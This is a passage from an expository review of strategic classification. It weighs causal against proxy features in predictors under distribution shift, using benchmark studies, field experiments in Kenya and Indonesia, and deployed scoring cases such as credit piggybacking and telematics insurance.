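The researchers trained 23 kinds of model on each of three feature sets (causal, arguably causal and all), with 50 settings each. This produced 3,450 classifiers for this task. The models included decision-tree ensembles, neural networks and methods designed for distribution shift. For each kind of model, the researchers kept the version that was most accurate on separate records from the training divisions.

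The predictors that used all 23 features were the most accurate both in the training divisions and in New England. Nastl and Hardt then removed the non-causal features one at a time. Accuracy in New England fell significantly when they removed marital status, for example, or relationship to the reference person. Neither is an obvious cause of income, but both carry information about a person's economic circumstances that was still useful in New England.

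No one can change any of the four causal features in response to a rule. A predictor restricted to them would be almost impossible to game without falsifying records, but it would also give people no way to improve their outcomes. The income task therefore can't test whether causal features encourage people to improve their outcomes, which is the main attraction of using them in strategic classification.

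### Accuracy inside and outside the training domains

The other tasks gave similar results. The comparisons in the table allow for ties within the margin of error.

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All features give the highest accuracy inside and outside the training domains | 16 of 16 |
| Arguably causal features do at least as well as causal features in both | 16 of 16 |
| Causal features do little more than predict the commoner outcome for everyone | 7 of 16 |
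| All features lose significantly less accuracy outside than causal features do | 7 of 16 |
| All features and arguably causal features lose about the same accuracy outside | 15 of 16 |

The larger losses of the causal predictors are surprising, because stability is supposed to be their advantage. The losses may be partly because many of these predictors hardly used their features. For example, if 30% of workers in the training divisions and 40% in New England earned more than $56,000, a classifier that predicted a low income for everyone would drop from 70% to 60% accuracy. This would happen even if people of the same age, sex, race and place of birth had the same income distribution in both areas. Hardly using the features also explains why causal features lost less accuracy than all features in one task, hospital mortality, where the causal predictor gave everyone the more common outcome.

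Nastl and Hardt tested whether causal predictors keep their accuracy across domains and whether they are the most accurate predictors available. Testing whether the conditional distribution is stable requires comparing outcomes across domains among people with the same values of the causal features.

Five of the tasks had anti-causal features. On their own, these features predicted no better than a constant guess in the training domains, and in two tasks their predictions were extremely poor outside those domains. Yet adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved accuracy outside the training domains in all five tasks. This fits the theory of the stable blanket, in which an effect of the outcome is worth using as long as nobody interferes with it. In the diabetes task, for example, the anti-causal features include high blood pressure and past strokes, and survey respondents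 had no reason to lie about these to a classifier.

### Checks for misclassified features

To see whether a single mistake in sorting the features could explain the results, Nastl and Hardt tried removing each causal feature, and adding each excluded feature to the arguably causal set, one at a time. In all but one task, removing a causal feature never produced a predictor that beat the all-features predictor outside the training domains. Adding a feature to the arguably causal set left accuracy there about the same or improved it.

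The exception was predicting whether students answer a question correctly in an online learning program, with different schools as the domains. Predictors did better at new schools when they left out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding. That skill almost certainly affects whether a student answers correctly, so dropping a cause helped. Nastl and Hardt don't explain the result, but they note that the mix of skills differs greatly between the training and test schools. A model may have learned little about skills that were rare in its training data, and so had to extrapolate at the test schools.

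They also tried 500 random subsets of the features in each of 14 tasks. Apart from a few subsets in the same learning-program task, none significantly outperformed the full set. This check is better at detecting common improvements than rare ones. The income task has about 8.4 million subsets, and if one in a thousand were better than the full set, 500 random draws would miss all of them 61% of the time. If every subset was equally likely to be drawn, only about two of the 500 would contain just arguably causal features, because one subset in 256 leaves out all eight of the other features.

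Together, the checks make it unlikely that one misplaced feature explains the results. They can't rule out several mistakes at once or include a cause that the survey never recorded.

### Causal methods on the same tasks

Eight tasks had enough training domains for IRM and four other causally motivated methods. None of the five did better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features, but they were usually more accurate than standard models trained on the causal features. Nastl and Hardt suggest that the methods may have found representations similar to these feature sets, or may have predicted poorly.

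Algorithms that try to discover causes from data were no more useful. Invariant causal prediction returned causal parents in one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt could run it. The PC algorithm, which infers causal links from tests of conditional independence, did so in four of 14 tasks. For diabetes, it returned only high blood pressure, which they classify as an effect.

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why ordinary training often beats causal methods on realistic benchmarks. The available domains usually don't contain enough information to identify the invariant features. Even when they do, those features may predict the outcome poorly in the target domain.

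Nastl and Hardt conclude that the theory's assumptions rarely hold in data of this kind, and that people who recommend causal methods should produce real datasets on which the methods succeed. They offer two candidates. In the first, a model trained on hospital records predicted a low risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma. Their risk was low because hospitals sent them to intensive care, so a doctor who used the model to decide who could stay at home would have put them in danger. In the second, a hospital changed its record system in 2008, and predictors trained on the raw measurements became much less accurate. Predictors that used measurements grouped into clinical concepts stayed accurate, though those concepts may not be causes.

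More recently, *CAFE* (2026) reports success using an estimated causal graph to guide the construction of new features. On census data, its predictors kept 91% to 95% of their original performance when tested in other states or a later year. But the method isn't restricted to causes, so its results don't contradict Nastl and Hardt. A high share of retained performance is also weak evidence by itself, because a poor predictor can retain all of its performance.

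### Whether the benchmarks contain harmful shifts

In many benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training domains are also more accurate outside them, a pattern researchers call "accuracy on the line". Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that this pattern reveals a fault in the benchmarks. If relying on an unstable proxy hurt models in the test domain, those that relied on it most would do well in training and badly in the test. Salaudeen and colleagues derive the conditions under which a shift between domains exposes this reliance. They find that most leading datasets show accuracy on the line, and so probably don't meet these conditions.

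The size of the shift also affects how a benchmark ranks the rules. In the lending example, the rule that used both income and credit lines kept its lead until the 84th applicant bought a line. A benchmark in which only 50 had done so would therefore rank that rule first, even though people were already gaming it.

Averages can also hide harmful shifts. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues used a search method called OODSelect to find subsets of standard test sets, sometimes more than half of the cases, in which models with higher accuracy in the training domains had lower accuracy on those cases. Because the method looks for such subsets, finding them does not show that a decision-maker is likely to face them. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found that training and test datasets for question answering often share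 misleading shortcuts, so a model can pass the test by using them.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) shows how much the composition of a test can matter. In its text-classification task, a cue about actors matches the label in some test examples and contradicts it in others.

| Test examples | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading cue | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Cue agrees with the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
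| Cue contradicts the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |

IRM has the higher worst-case accuracy, while ordinary training has the higher average accuracy if the three groups are equally large. In a test made up only of the last two groups, IRM would have the higher accuracy once the cue contradicted the label in about 60% of examples. One side of the dispute cares about average accuracy and the other about the worst case, so both could cite this table.

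### A reanalysis of three tasks

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps between causal and all-feature predictors: income, public health coverage and voting. It used plots from Nastl and Hardt that show how much each feature's relation to the outcome changed between domains. The relation changed most for many of the causal features, including race and place of birth in the income task, and barely changed for many non-causal features, so unsurprisingly the predictors that used every feature did better.

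Machlanski and colleagues infer that the features were wrongly classified as causes or that unrecorded variables affected both them and the outcome. But race could be a real cause whose effect varies between regions, because its effect on income depends partly on how employers treat people. Nastl and Hardt expect such variation and cite research in which smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California.

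The plots can't distinguish between these explanations, because the theory guarantees stability only for the outcome's distribution given all its causes together. In the earlier lending example, income was a true cause of repayment, yet the repayment rate at each income level differed between the two regions.

Machlanski and colleagues also simulated data from the equation

y = ax + s(b · r) + noise

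where x is the causal feature, r stands for the other features, and s is 1 in training. They found that the causal predictor did worse in the test when s stayed at 1 and better when s changed to −1. We can work out what happens in between. Suppose the noise and the term b · r each have variance 1 and are independent of x and of each other.

| Value of s in the test | Squared error, all features | Squared error, x only |
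|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 5.00 | 2.00 |

In the simulation, the causal predictor does better only when the other features' link to the outcome has lost more than half its strength. This threshold doesn't depend on how informative those features are. But the simulation assumes that the causal link stays fixed, and the plots suggest that this was often untrue of the features labelled causal in the real tasks.

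### Which replies can be tested

Defenders of causal prediction can reply to Nastl and Hardt that the shifts in these tasks were too mild. To test this, researchers could rank many domains by how much the proxies' relation to the outcome has changed, and check whether causal predictors catch up as the change grows. They would need to choose the datasets before seeing which predictor performs better. Datasets picked because ordinary training fails on them could show that causal methods help with such failures, but not how often the failures occur. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which researchers could identify before comparing predictors.

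The shifts in these tasks were also not caused by people responding to a classifier. In simulations by Nastl and Hardt, using all features gave the best accuracy except under a strong shift that affected only the effects of the outcome. People who game a proxy cause this kind of shift. Testing whether causal features predict better in that case requires data from people who knew the rule and had a reason to respond, which the 16 tasks lack. The tasks do show what a decision-maker gives up by using only causal features if nobody games the proxies. In seven of them, restricting the predictor to the strict causal set removed almost all its ability to distinguish people with different outcomes.

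The reply that some causal parents are unrecorded is harder to test. Researchers can add newly recorded causes to a dataset and check whether the relationship between the recorded causes and the outcome becomes more stable across domains, or hide known causes and check whether it becomes less stable. But if the relationship still varies, a defender of the theory can always suggest another missing cause. The reply may defend the theory, but it doesn't help a bank, which also lacks a complete list of causes.

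The remaining reply is that the theory guarantees the lowest worst-case risk rather than the best average. Testing on one domain per task gives little evidence about the worst case. Researchers could hold out many domains in turn and report each predictor's lowest accuracy. If a causal predictor did badly in any of them, either the theory's conditions failed there or its guarantee was too weak to be useful. Good results in all of them would not establish the guarantee, because a future domain could be worse than any tested.

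A decision-maker may not need to settle the general dispute if it can get a few labelled cases from the new setting. Kostin and colleagues study a learner that has plenty of old data and several candidate feature sets, some of which may be invariant. For linear regression, they prove that the number of new cases needed to identify the best candidate is inversely proportional to the gap in expected loss between it and the others. A gap of 0.01 therefore requires about ten times as many cases as a gap of 0.1. Large shifts tend to produce large gaps, so a small sample is most useful when the wrong choice would greatly increase the loss. For a bank, the new cases would be applicants who had already responded to its rule. But the proof assumes that the new setting stays fixed, and applicants may respond differently once the bank switches to another set of features.

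## Field experiments with scoring rules people can game

Two randomized experiments, in Kenya and Indonesia, observed real people who had a reason to change what a scoring rule measured.

### Paying people to use their phones like high earners

Many lenders in Kenya score applicants with an app that records how they use their phones. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) built a similar app for *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so the app paid people according to its predictions of their income, intelligence or overall phone activity. A survey at enrolment supplied their true income and other personal details.

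Each week, the app assigned participants at random to one of three conditions:

- In control weeks, they received no incentive to change anything, which revealed their natural behaviour.
- In weeks with a simple challenge, the app paid or charged them for one behaviour, for example 3 shillings for each text they sent.
- In weeks with a complex challenge, they could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed that they were, for instance, high earners.

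The simple challenges measured how costly each behaviour was to manipulate. Suppose a rule pays β cents per action, and a person's natural level of the behaviour is x₀. The model assumes that she chooses the level x that maximizes

βx − c(x − x₀)²/(2γ)

where c is the cost of manipulating the behaviour and γ is her gaming ability. Her best choice is

x = x₀ + γβ/c

Because Björkegren and colleagues set β at random, they could estimate c from how much behaviour changed in the paid weeks. Paying one cent per text increased texts sent by about 25 a week. In the full model, the estimated cost was 0.035 for a text sent and 0.591 for a call made. For someone with γ = 1, one cent per action would therefore produce about 29 extra texts but fewer than two extra calls. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation 2.5 times as easy as those at the 10th.

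Incoming calls and texts were harder to manipulate than outgoing ones, and complex measures were harder to manipulate than simple ones. For example, people found it easier to change the average length of their calls than to change how much the lengths varied.

### A rule that anticipates the response

A standard regression chooses the weights that best fit people's natural behaviour. The robust rule of Björkegren and colleagues chooses the weights that will fit best after people respond. With one behaviour, it minimizes the average of

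[y − β₀ − β(x₀ + γβ/c)]²

where y is the payment that the person's true characteristics warrant and β₀ is the intercept. As in Frankel and Kartik's model, the reason to reduce the weights is unequal gaming. The response changes the payment by γβ²/c, so halving a weight cuts this distortion to a quarter.

Each rule could use at most three behaviours, so that it was simple enough to explain. The table shows the rules for the income challenge, in cents per action.

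| Behaviour | Cost of manipulation | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.591 | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.038 | +0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0.058 | 0 | −0.121 |

The robust rule keeps most of the weight on calls, which are costly to manipulate, and removes most of the weight on texts sent.

Anticipating responses can also work much faster than retraining. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues designed to show how standard methods fail, an ordinary regression's squared error rose from 0.27 to 3,961 once people responded. Refitting on all the accumulated data reduced the error to 626 after one round and 8.4 after two, but reaching 1.96 took about a thousand rounds. The robust rule, which anticipates responses, had an error of 1.94 from the start. Its error was 10.8 when it used cost estimates twice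 the true values and ignored links between behaviours.

### Errors with a hidden and a published formula

In the complex challenges, some participants saw only the offer, while others also saw the formula and could try out different behaviours in a calculator. The app randomly assigned people to the standard or the robust rule. The table gives the root mean squared error of the payments, in dollars. The average payment was about $3 a week.

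| Target and condition | Standard rule | Robust rule | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, hidden formula | 3.24 | 3.23 | 85 |
| Income, published formula | 3.87 | 3.66 | 91 standard, 74 robust |
| All three targets, hidden formula | 4.00 | 3.80 | 230 |
| All three targets, published formula | 4.93 | 4.31 | 252 standard, 216 robust |

Across the three targets, publishing the standard rule's formula raised its error by 23%. When both rules were published, the robust rule's error was 13% lower than the standard rule's, and only 8% higher than the standard rule's error when hidden. On data from the control weeks, the robust rule's error was about 1% higher than the standard rule's, so using it would add little error if people didn't game the rule.

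A later version of the paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), reports standard errors. Publishing the standard rule worsened its performance by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points), and publishing the robust rule worsened its performance by 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points). The loss was therefore 59% smaller with the robust rule, but the standard error of 18.7 points means the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 96%.

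The changes in behaviour were harder to detect. In the income challenge, people who saw the formula made about 12 more calls and sent about 16 fewer texts, as the formula encouraged, but the standard errors were 9 and 15. People who saw only the offer tended to move in the opposite direction, again within the margin of error. The model predicted that publication would add at most $0.15 to the error across the three targets, but it added $0.31. The evidence that the robust rule paid people more accurately is therefore stronger than the evidence that the model correctly describes how they respond.

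Changes in behaviour during the study could also have affected the 23% estimate, which comes from comparing hidden and published formulas. Nobody received a hidden challenge after seeing the formula for the same target, so the hidden weeks tended to come earlier. The comparison between the two published rules doesn't have this problem.

Most lenders could not run weeks of paid experiments before publishing a rule. In an appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) instead estimated the costs of manipulating phone behavior from hypothetical survey questions. In the experiment, calls cost about 14 times as much to manipulate as texts, while the survey answers implied a ratio of only 1.4. The survey estimates still produced a useful rule for predicting income. The model's forecast error after publication was $3.88 for the standard rule, $3.64 for a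 robust rule based on the survey and $3.59 for one based on the experiment.

### Cost of manipulation and causation as rival criteria

The robust rule weights features by how hard they are to change, whether or not they cause the outcome. This often favours the same features as a causal criterion. Both criteria support using income if it is hard to raise, and both weigh against using a shared credit line if access is easy to get.

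Choosing features that are hard to manipulate can give different results from choosing features that cause repayment. A bank account held for 20 years is a proxy that is nearly impossible to acquire quickly, so a bank concerned about manipulation would use it, while a causal predictor would leave it out. Setting up automatic payments takes a few minutes and may well make people more likely to pay on time. A bank that favored features that are hard to manipulate would give this one little weight, although a borrower who set up automatic payments to get a loan would also become a better risk.

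Björkegren and colleagues describe restricting a rule to causes as an extreme case in which some features are impossible to manipulate and all others are free to manipulate. That description doesn't fit the causal argument, which assumes that people will change the causes and that the outcome will change too. They note that such changes may be desirable, as when an exam leads students to study, but their model leaves them out because it holds the outcome fixed.

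An example shows what can go wrong under each criterion. Let financial health be Y = X + U, where X and U are independent, each with variance 1. The bank predicts Y with weight w on X, and applicants respond by raising X by 3wγ, where γ has variance 1 and is unrelated to X and U. The bank corrects its intercept for the average response.

| Effect of raising X | Squared error with a weight of 1 | Squared error with a weight of 1/3 |
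|---|---|---|
| Y rises by the same amount | 1.00 | 1.89 |
| Y stays the same | 10.00 | 1.56 |

The best weight is 1/3 if raising X leaves Y unchanged. If raising X also raises Y by the same amount, the best weight is 1, however easy X is to change. A bank that knows only how easily people can change X can therefore nearly double its error by treating improvement as gaming, and a bank that wrongly believes X causes Y can make a far larger mistake. To choose the best weight, the bank needs to know both how much people will change X and how that change affects Y. Horowitz and Rosenfeld's algorithm uses both kinds of information.

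The Kenyan experiment didn't compare the two criteria. Sending fewer texts for a week is unlikely to raise anyone's income, so a predictor limited to causal parents would probably have had no features to use. It would have paid everyone the same amount, and nobody could have gamed it.

This constant rule would probably have predicted income more accurately than both published income rules. The standard three-feature rule explained only about 2% of the variation in income, so its error before any gaming was about 1% lower than that of a constant payment, and publishing the formula raised the error of either rule by far more than that. For overall phone activity, the three features explained 62% of the variation, and a constant payment's error would have been about 60% higher than theirs before anyone responded. Leaving out the proxies would therefore have reduced accuracy very little for income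 but a great deal for overall phone activity.

### A poverty census that covered 25 million households

Many governments can't observe the incomes of poor households, so they predict them from housing and possessions, a method economists call a proxy-means test. A household that expects a television to count against it has a reason to hide its television or not buy one. *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) tested whether households in Indonesia did either.

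The government's 2015 census for targeting benefits covered 25 million households. Banerjee and colleagues randomly varied two of its questions across the country's 34 provinces. One question was about either flat-screen televisions or the number of rooms in the home. The other, varied separately, was about either active SIM cards or modern toilets. Every household therefore answered the same number of questions.

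Officials held meetings in every village and urban neighbourhood to explain that the census would help decide who received benefits. They kept the formula secret, and households had no way of knowing that it did not use the new questions. The government also tended to repeat questions from one census to the next, so a household could expect a new television to count against it in a few years.

About six months later, a separate national survey asked nearly 300,000 households what they owned. In provinces where the census had asked about televisions, the share of households that reported a flat-screen television was 1.7 percentage points lower, a drop of about 15%. The other three questions had no detectable effect. A year later, the effect on reported televisions had disappeared.

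Retailers' sales data showed no matching fall in purchases. Television sales would have had to drop by 61% to reduce ownership by 15% in six months. In their preferred analysis, Banerjee and colleagues ruled out a drop of more than about 4%, and they conclude that misreporting accounted for at least 96% of the decline in reported ownership. Phone companies' records also showed no detectable change in the number of SIM cards, but these estimates were much less precise because there were only 34 provinces.

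Televisions may have been the exception because they are easy to hide and look like a sign of wealth. Banerjee and colleagues used a reconstruction of the official formula to estimate that owners who denied having a television could raise their chance of qualifying for benefits by up to 12 percentage points. For the other features, the figure was between 3.5 and 7 points.

These results are evidence against the premise that people always game a proxy heavily. If 11% of households owned a flat-screen television and 9.3% reported it, fewer than 2% of the households that reported having none would have been hiding one. The answers would still have been almost as informative about ownership as before. A government that dropped the question for fear of gaming would have lost useful information to avoid a small error.

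But the follow-up survey did not affect who received benefits, so people gained nothing by lying in it. They may lie more often in the next census, when benefits depend on their answers. The experiment also tested a secret formula with 34 housing and asset variables. Banerjee and colleagues caution that simpler rules may cause larger distortions, citing people in England and Scotland who boarded up their windows when the government taxed windows.

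The Kenyan participants, by contrast, could see a formula with three features and collect their reward within days. That may be why publishing the formula did so much more damage. But the experiments also differed in their populations, rewards and outcomes, so comparing them can't show how much secrecy, complexity or delay reduces gaming.

### The experiment nobody has run

No field or laboratory experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly compared causal and proxy features by letting real people respond to rules based on each. The closest work, *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025), distinguishes causal from non-causal features, but it uses simulated applicants, with language models advising them on where to put their effort. It also assumes that causes take more effort to change than proxies. If that were generally true, weighting features by the effort needed to change them would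 tend to favour causes, but neither this study nor the Kenyan experiment tests the assumption.

Simulated applicants are a poor substitute for real ones if people don't weigh costs and benefits as the models assume. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites two 2025 studies which suggest that people's manipulation differs substantially from what the rational model predicts. It proposes replacing that model with one based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gains, losses and risks. Such differences would also affect the Kenyan method, because it uses people's responses to simple payments to predict their responses to a complete scoring rule.

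A direct test would randomly assign people to a published rule based on either causes or proxies, then measure their outcomes as well as their features. It would have to last much longer than the weekly challenges in Kenya, because a short experiment would mostly capture gaming. People can send fewer texts within a day, but they may need months to find a better job, and a lender would then have to wait to see whether they repaid.

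## Observations of deployed scoring systems

Lenders, search engines and governments have used scoring rules for years, long enough for people to learn the rules and for loans to go bad. These systems cover longer periods than the Kenyan experiment could, but in most cases nobody assigned people to different rules at random. In the five cases below, someone changed what a score measured, and the features range from pure proxies to a cause of the outcome.

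### Renting a stranger's credit history

The shared credit line in the lending model corresponds to a real practice in the United States, where a card holder can add another person to her account as an authorized user. The authorized user may spend on the card but does not owe the debt. The account's whole history then appears in the user's credit file, including the years before the user was added. Federal rules require lenders to consider accounts that spouses share. Card companies generally report all authorized users without saying which ones are spouses, so scoring models have traditionally treated them all alike.

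In 2007, companies began to sell piggybacking on strangers' credit accounts. According to the Federal Reserve working paper *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010; journal version Brevoort, Avery and Canner, 2013), buyers paid $1,000 to $2,000 and the account holder could earn about $200 a month. The buyer got neither a card nor an account number, so the purchase could change her credit score without changing her finances.

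Before this trade began, the feature was informative. In the study's 2003 sample of 232,467 people, about 35% were authorized users on at least one account. Their average VantageScore, a commercial credit score that ignores such accounts, was 784, compared with 729 for everyone else. Authorized users therefore tended to have better records on their own accounts. Avery and colleagues suggest that an authorized user may depend on the account holder for financial support, which would make the account a sign of family backing, as in the lending model.

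To find out how much a buyer could gain, researchers built a scoring model that imitates commercial ones and simulated adding one account to every file. The account was 16 years old, with a $15,000 limit and no missed payments. The model's scores run from 0 to 100, and one point is worth roughly five FICO points.

| Group | Average score before | Average rise | Subprime borrowers who move up a segment |
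|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50.0 | 6.9 | 28% |
| Two or fewer accounts of their own | 44.6 | 19.4 | 50% |
| Oldest account under two years old | 37.9 | 22.4 | 43% |
| Two or more recent delinquencies | 11.3 | 5.8 | 8% |

A person with few accounts would gain the equivalent of nearly 100 FICO points from the simulated account. This is close to an upper bound, because the simulated account is better than most accounts on offer. It is also only an estimate of what buyers could gain. Avery and colleagues did not try to count actual buyers, and thought it would be difficult if not impossible to identify them in credit records.

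FICO, the company behind the most widely known American credit score, later ran its own simulations and presented them in court against a firm that sold piggybacking. Duque-Ribeiro reports in *FICO assists FTC in case against credit repair organization* that adding a clean account rarely raised a low score into the 700s quickly. This is consistent with the Federal Reserve simulation, in which fewer than 1% of subprime borrowers reached the prime segment. The sellers exaggerated, but a move from subprime to near-prime can still be worth paying for.

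### FICO's plan and its retreat

In June 2007, Fair Isaac (now FICO) announced that its next formula, FICO 08, would ignore authorized-user accounts. It said the new formula would predict better than the old one even without them. The following year it reversed the decision. FICO estimated that more than 50 million Americans were legitimate authorized users, and announced a technique that would keep their accounts in the score while reducing the effect of tampering. It did not explain in the announcement how the technique worked. American Banker noted that removing the accounts altogether would apparently have conflicted with the law on spouses' credit histories.

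Avery and colleagues refitted their model without the accounts to estimate how much accuracy would have been lost. They measured accuracy with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap, in percentage points, between the share of bad borrowers and the share of good borrowers who score below the same cutoff. A higher value means the score separates the two groups better.

| Group | With authorized-user accounts | Without them |
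|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 57.1 | 57.0 |
| Two or fewer accounts of their own | 42.7 | 40.2 |
| Three to five accounts | 51.6 | 53.6 |
| Oldest account under two years old | 37.7 | 36.7 |

The loss is negligible overall but larger for people with thin files, about whom a lender knows little else. These people are also among those who gain most from buying a place, so a lender can't protect itself from gaming in this group without giving up information it needs about them. The improvement for people with three to five accounts suggests that small differences may not be meaningful.

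Because the data predate the trade in accounts, the table shows how much accuracy is lost by dropping the proxy when hardly anyone games it. Nobody has published how much accuracy a lender lost by keeping the proxy once people were buying places on accounts. FICO's eventual choice resembles Frankel and Kartik's advice to give less weight to a figure people can manipulate without removing it, although the company also had a legal reason to keep the accounts.

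### A feature that cost nothing to fake

The keywords meta tag is a line in a web page's code where the author can list the page's subjects. An honest list helps a search engine predict whether the page will satisfy a searcher, because the page's content determines both the list and the searcher's satisfaction. Adding a word to the list doesn't change what the searcher reads, so the tag is a proxy.

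The keywords meta tag is also very easy to manipulate. Adding words takes almost no effort, and ordinary visitors never see them, so a misleading list doesn't put readers off. Google (2009) explained that it had ignored the tag in web rankings for many years because site owners abused it so often. It gave the example of a business adding a rival's name to its own tag, and said this has no effect. Search Engine Roundtable's *Does Google Use The Meta Keywords Tag For Rankings?* (2023) confirms that the policy had not changed.

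Google published no figures on how much the abuse had damaged its results or how much they improved without the tag. Ignoring the tag was probably an easy decision, because a search engine can read the page itself and loses little without the author's summary. Google and other search engines also came to use links from other sites. Links take more effort to fake than the tag, but they are still proxies rather than causes, since a link doesn't make a page more useful to the searcher.

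### When lenders respond instead of borrowers

Lenders bundled many of the American subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006 and sold them to investors, a practice called securitization. Investors saw only certain reported facts, such as the borrower's credit score and the loan's size relative to the home's value. A lender that talked to the borrower could also learn what economists call soft information, such as how secure her job was or whether she had large expenses coming. A lender that keeps a loan has good reason to collect soft information, while one that plans to sell the loan mainly needs the reported facts to look good.

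Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, found that as securitization grew, lenders came to base interest rates only on variables that investors could see. As a result, a default model fitted to loans from the period of low securitization predicted too few defaults in the period of high securitization. Rajan and colleagues treat this as an instance of the Lucas critique. According to their 2009 abstract, the errors occurred among borrowers with little documentation, low credit scores and large loans relative to the home's value, for whom soft information matters most.

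This could happen without any borrower faking anything. The mechanism is the same as in the earlier example, where loan officers interview low earners. Once the interviews stop, approved borrowers have the same recorded incomes as before, but fewer of them repay.

Using only causal features would not have prevented the failure. A large loan relative to the home's value plausibly causes default, because the owner has less of her own money to lose by walking away. But the default rate at a given loan-to-value ratio also depended on how carefully lenders had screened borrowers. No single operator could repair the rule, because lenders, rating agencies and investors each used their own models.

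The change in how lenders set interest rates is the strongest part of this evidence, because it shows the altered behaviour directly. The pattern of defaults is easier to explain in other ways. When house prices fall, owners with the largest loans relative to the value of their homes are the first to owe more than the home is worth. Applicants can also overstate their incomes most easily on loans that require little documentation. And default models have failed in periods when private securitization barely existed, so securitization can't be the only cause of their failures.

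### Scores just below the cutoff in Colombia

Colombia used a poverty index to decide which households qualified for welfare programmes. Interviewers recorded facts about housing, schooling and possessions, and a formula turned them into a score. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) examined these scores. After local officials learned the formula, the distribution of scores developed a sharp break at the eligibility cutoff, with many more households just below it than just above. The break was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that officials lowered scores to win votes.

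The index included both causes of household income and proxies for it. Schooling affects what a household can earn, while possessions mostly reflect what it has already earned. Including causes did not protect the index from manipulation, because people who altered a form changed the recorded schooling or housing without changing the household's actual circumstances. Colombia later replaced the index with a redesigned version.

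A cluster at a cutoff is good evidence that someone responded to the rule, since poverty itself would not produce a jump at an administrative threshold. It doesn't prove gaming, because people who honestly improve also cluster there. In Colombia, the timing and the link to elections point to false records. The size of the break measures only how many households ended up on the wrong side of the cutoff, not how well the index ranked everyone else.

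Secrecy may help explain why the Indonesian census had so little misreporting, but in Colombia the officials who knew the formula could also influence the forms.

### Safer driving while the device is on

Some car insurers install a device that records speed, braking and acceleration, and use the data to set the premium. *Data Mining of Telematics Data* (2023) links more claims to large changes in speed, higher top speeds, night driving and frequent harsh braking. Speed plainly affects accidents. Harsh braking may be partly a symptom of something else, such as following too closely, but driving style as a whole is about as clear a cause of accidents as any feature in a scoring system is of the outcome it predicts.

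*The Role of Monitoring Effect in Risk Classification* (Lee, Li and Liu, 2025) analysed a year-long randomized field experiment by an insurer and a large Asian car rental company. Drivers drove less harshly while a device monitored them, and the riskiest drivers changed the most. After monitoring ended, most drivers kept part of the improvement out of habit, but some drove more dangerously than they had before.

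An insurer can correct for a uniform improvement, as a bank can for uniform inflation, but unequal improvement hides the differences the insurer wants to measure. Suppose half of drivers are careful and average 4 harsh manoeuvres per 100 km, while the other half are risky and average 10. Each group's recorded figures are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, and the insurer classifies everyone above a threshold as risky.

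| Effect of monitoring | Averages while monitored | Dividing line | Drivers misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 and 10 | 7 | 7% |
| Everyone drops by 2 | 2 and 8 | 5 | 7% |
| Careful drivers drop by 1, risky ones by 3 | 3 and 7 | 5 | 16% |

The average drop is 2 in both of the last two rows, so an insurer that knows only the average will move the line to 5 in each case and expect the same accuracy. Lee and colleagues likewise found that a firm can more than double its misclassification rate if it allows for monitoring but ignores how drivers' responses to it vary with their underlying risk. The device then classifies drivers less accurately than a traditional customer profile. Lee and colleagues propose pilot studies to measure this variation. Correcting for it can make classification more accurate than using profiles alone.

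This case is a harder test of the causal argument than the others. The theory predicts that rented accounts and stuffed keywords will mislead, so those failures support it. In the subprime and Colombian cases, someone other than the scored person changed the screening or the records, which violates the theory's stated conditions. Here the scored people themselves responded, without falsifying anything, by changing something that affects accidents, and a causal predictor is supposed to keep working when people respond that way.

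A defender can answer that the insurer used the wrong variable. Next year's accidents depend on how people drive next year, and the device recorded how they drove this year:

driving habits → driving while monitored
driving habits → later driving → later accidents

In this graph, monitored driving is a proxy for later driving because the same habits cause both. Habit formation adds a weak arrow from monitored driving to later driving. The relation between how someone drives on a given day and her risk of an accident that day may not have changed.

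*Buying Data from Consumers* examines an American insurance programme that monitors new customers' driving only during their first term. It finds that drivers become safer while monitored, judging by their insurance claims, so the outcome changed along with the cause. The monitoring scores remained highly predictive of risk after monitoring ended, which suggests that such data can still be useful when people change their behaviour only temporarily.

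The defence is sound, but it makes the theory harder to use. An insurer sets a premium for the coming period before the causes of accidents in that period have happened. A bank has the same problem when it checks an applicant's income once and then lends for five years. Income from a temporary second job is real and may help with the first few payments, but it is a poor predictor of whether the applicant will repay the rest of the loan. Continuous monitoring would bring the recorded cause and the outcome into the same period, but it would require watching drivers permanently.

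### How the cases compare

| Feature | Causal status | Who responded | Evidence of the effect | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized-user account | Proxy | Borrowers | Simulated: 28% of subprime borrowers could move up a segment | FICO planned to drop it, then kept it with protection |
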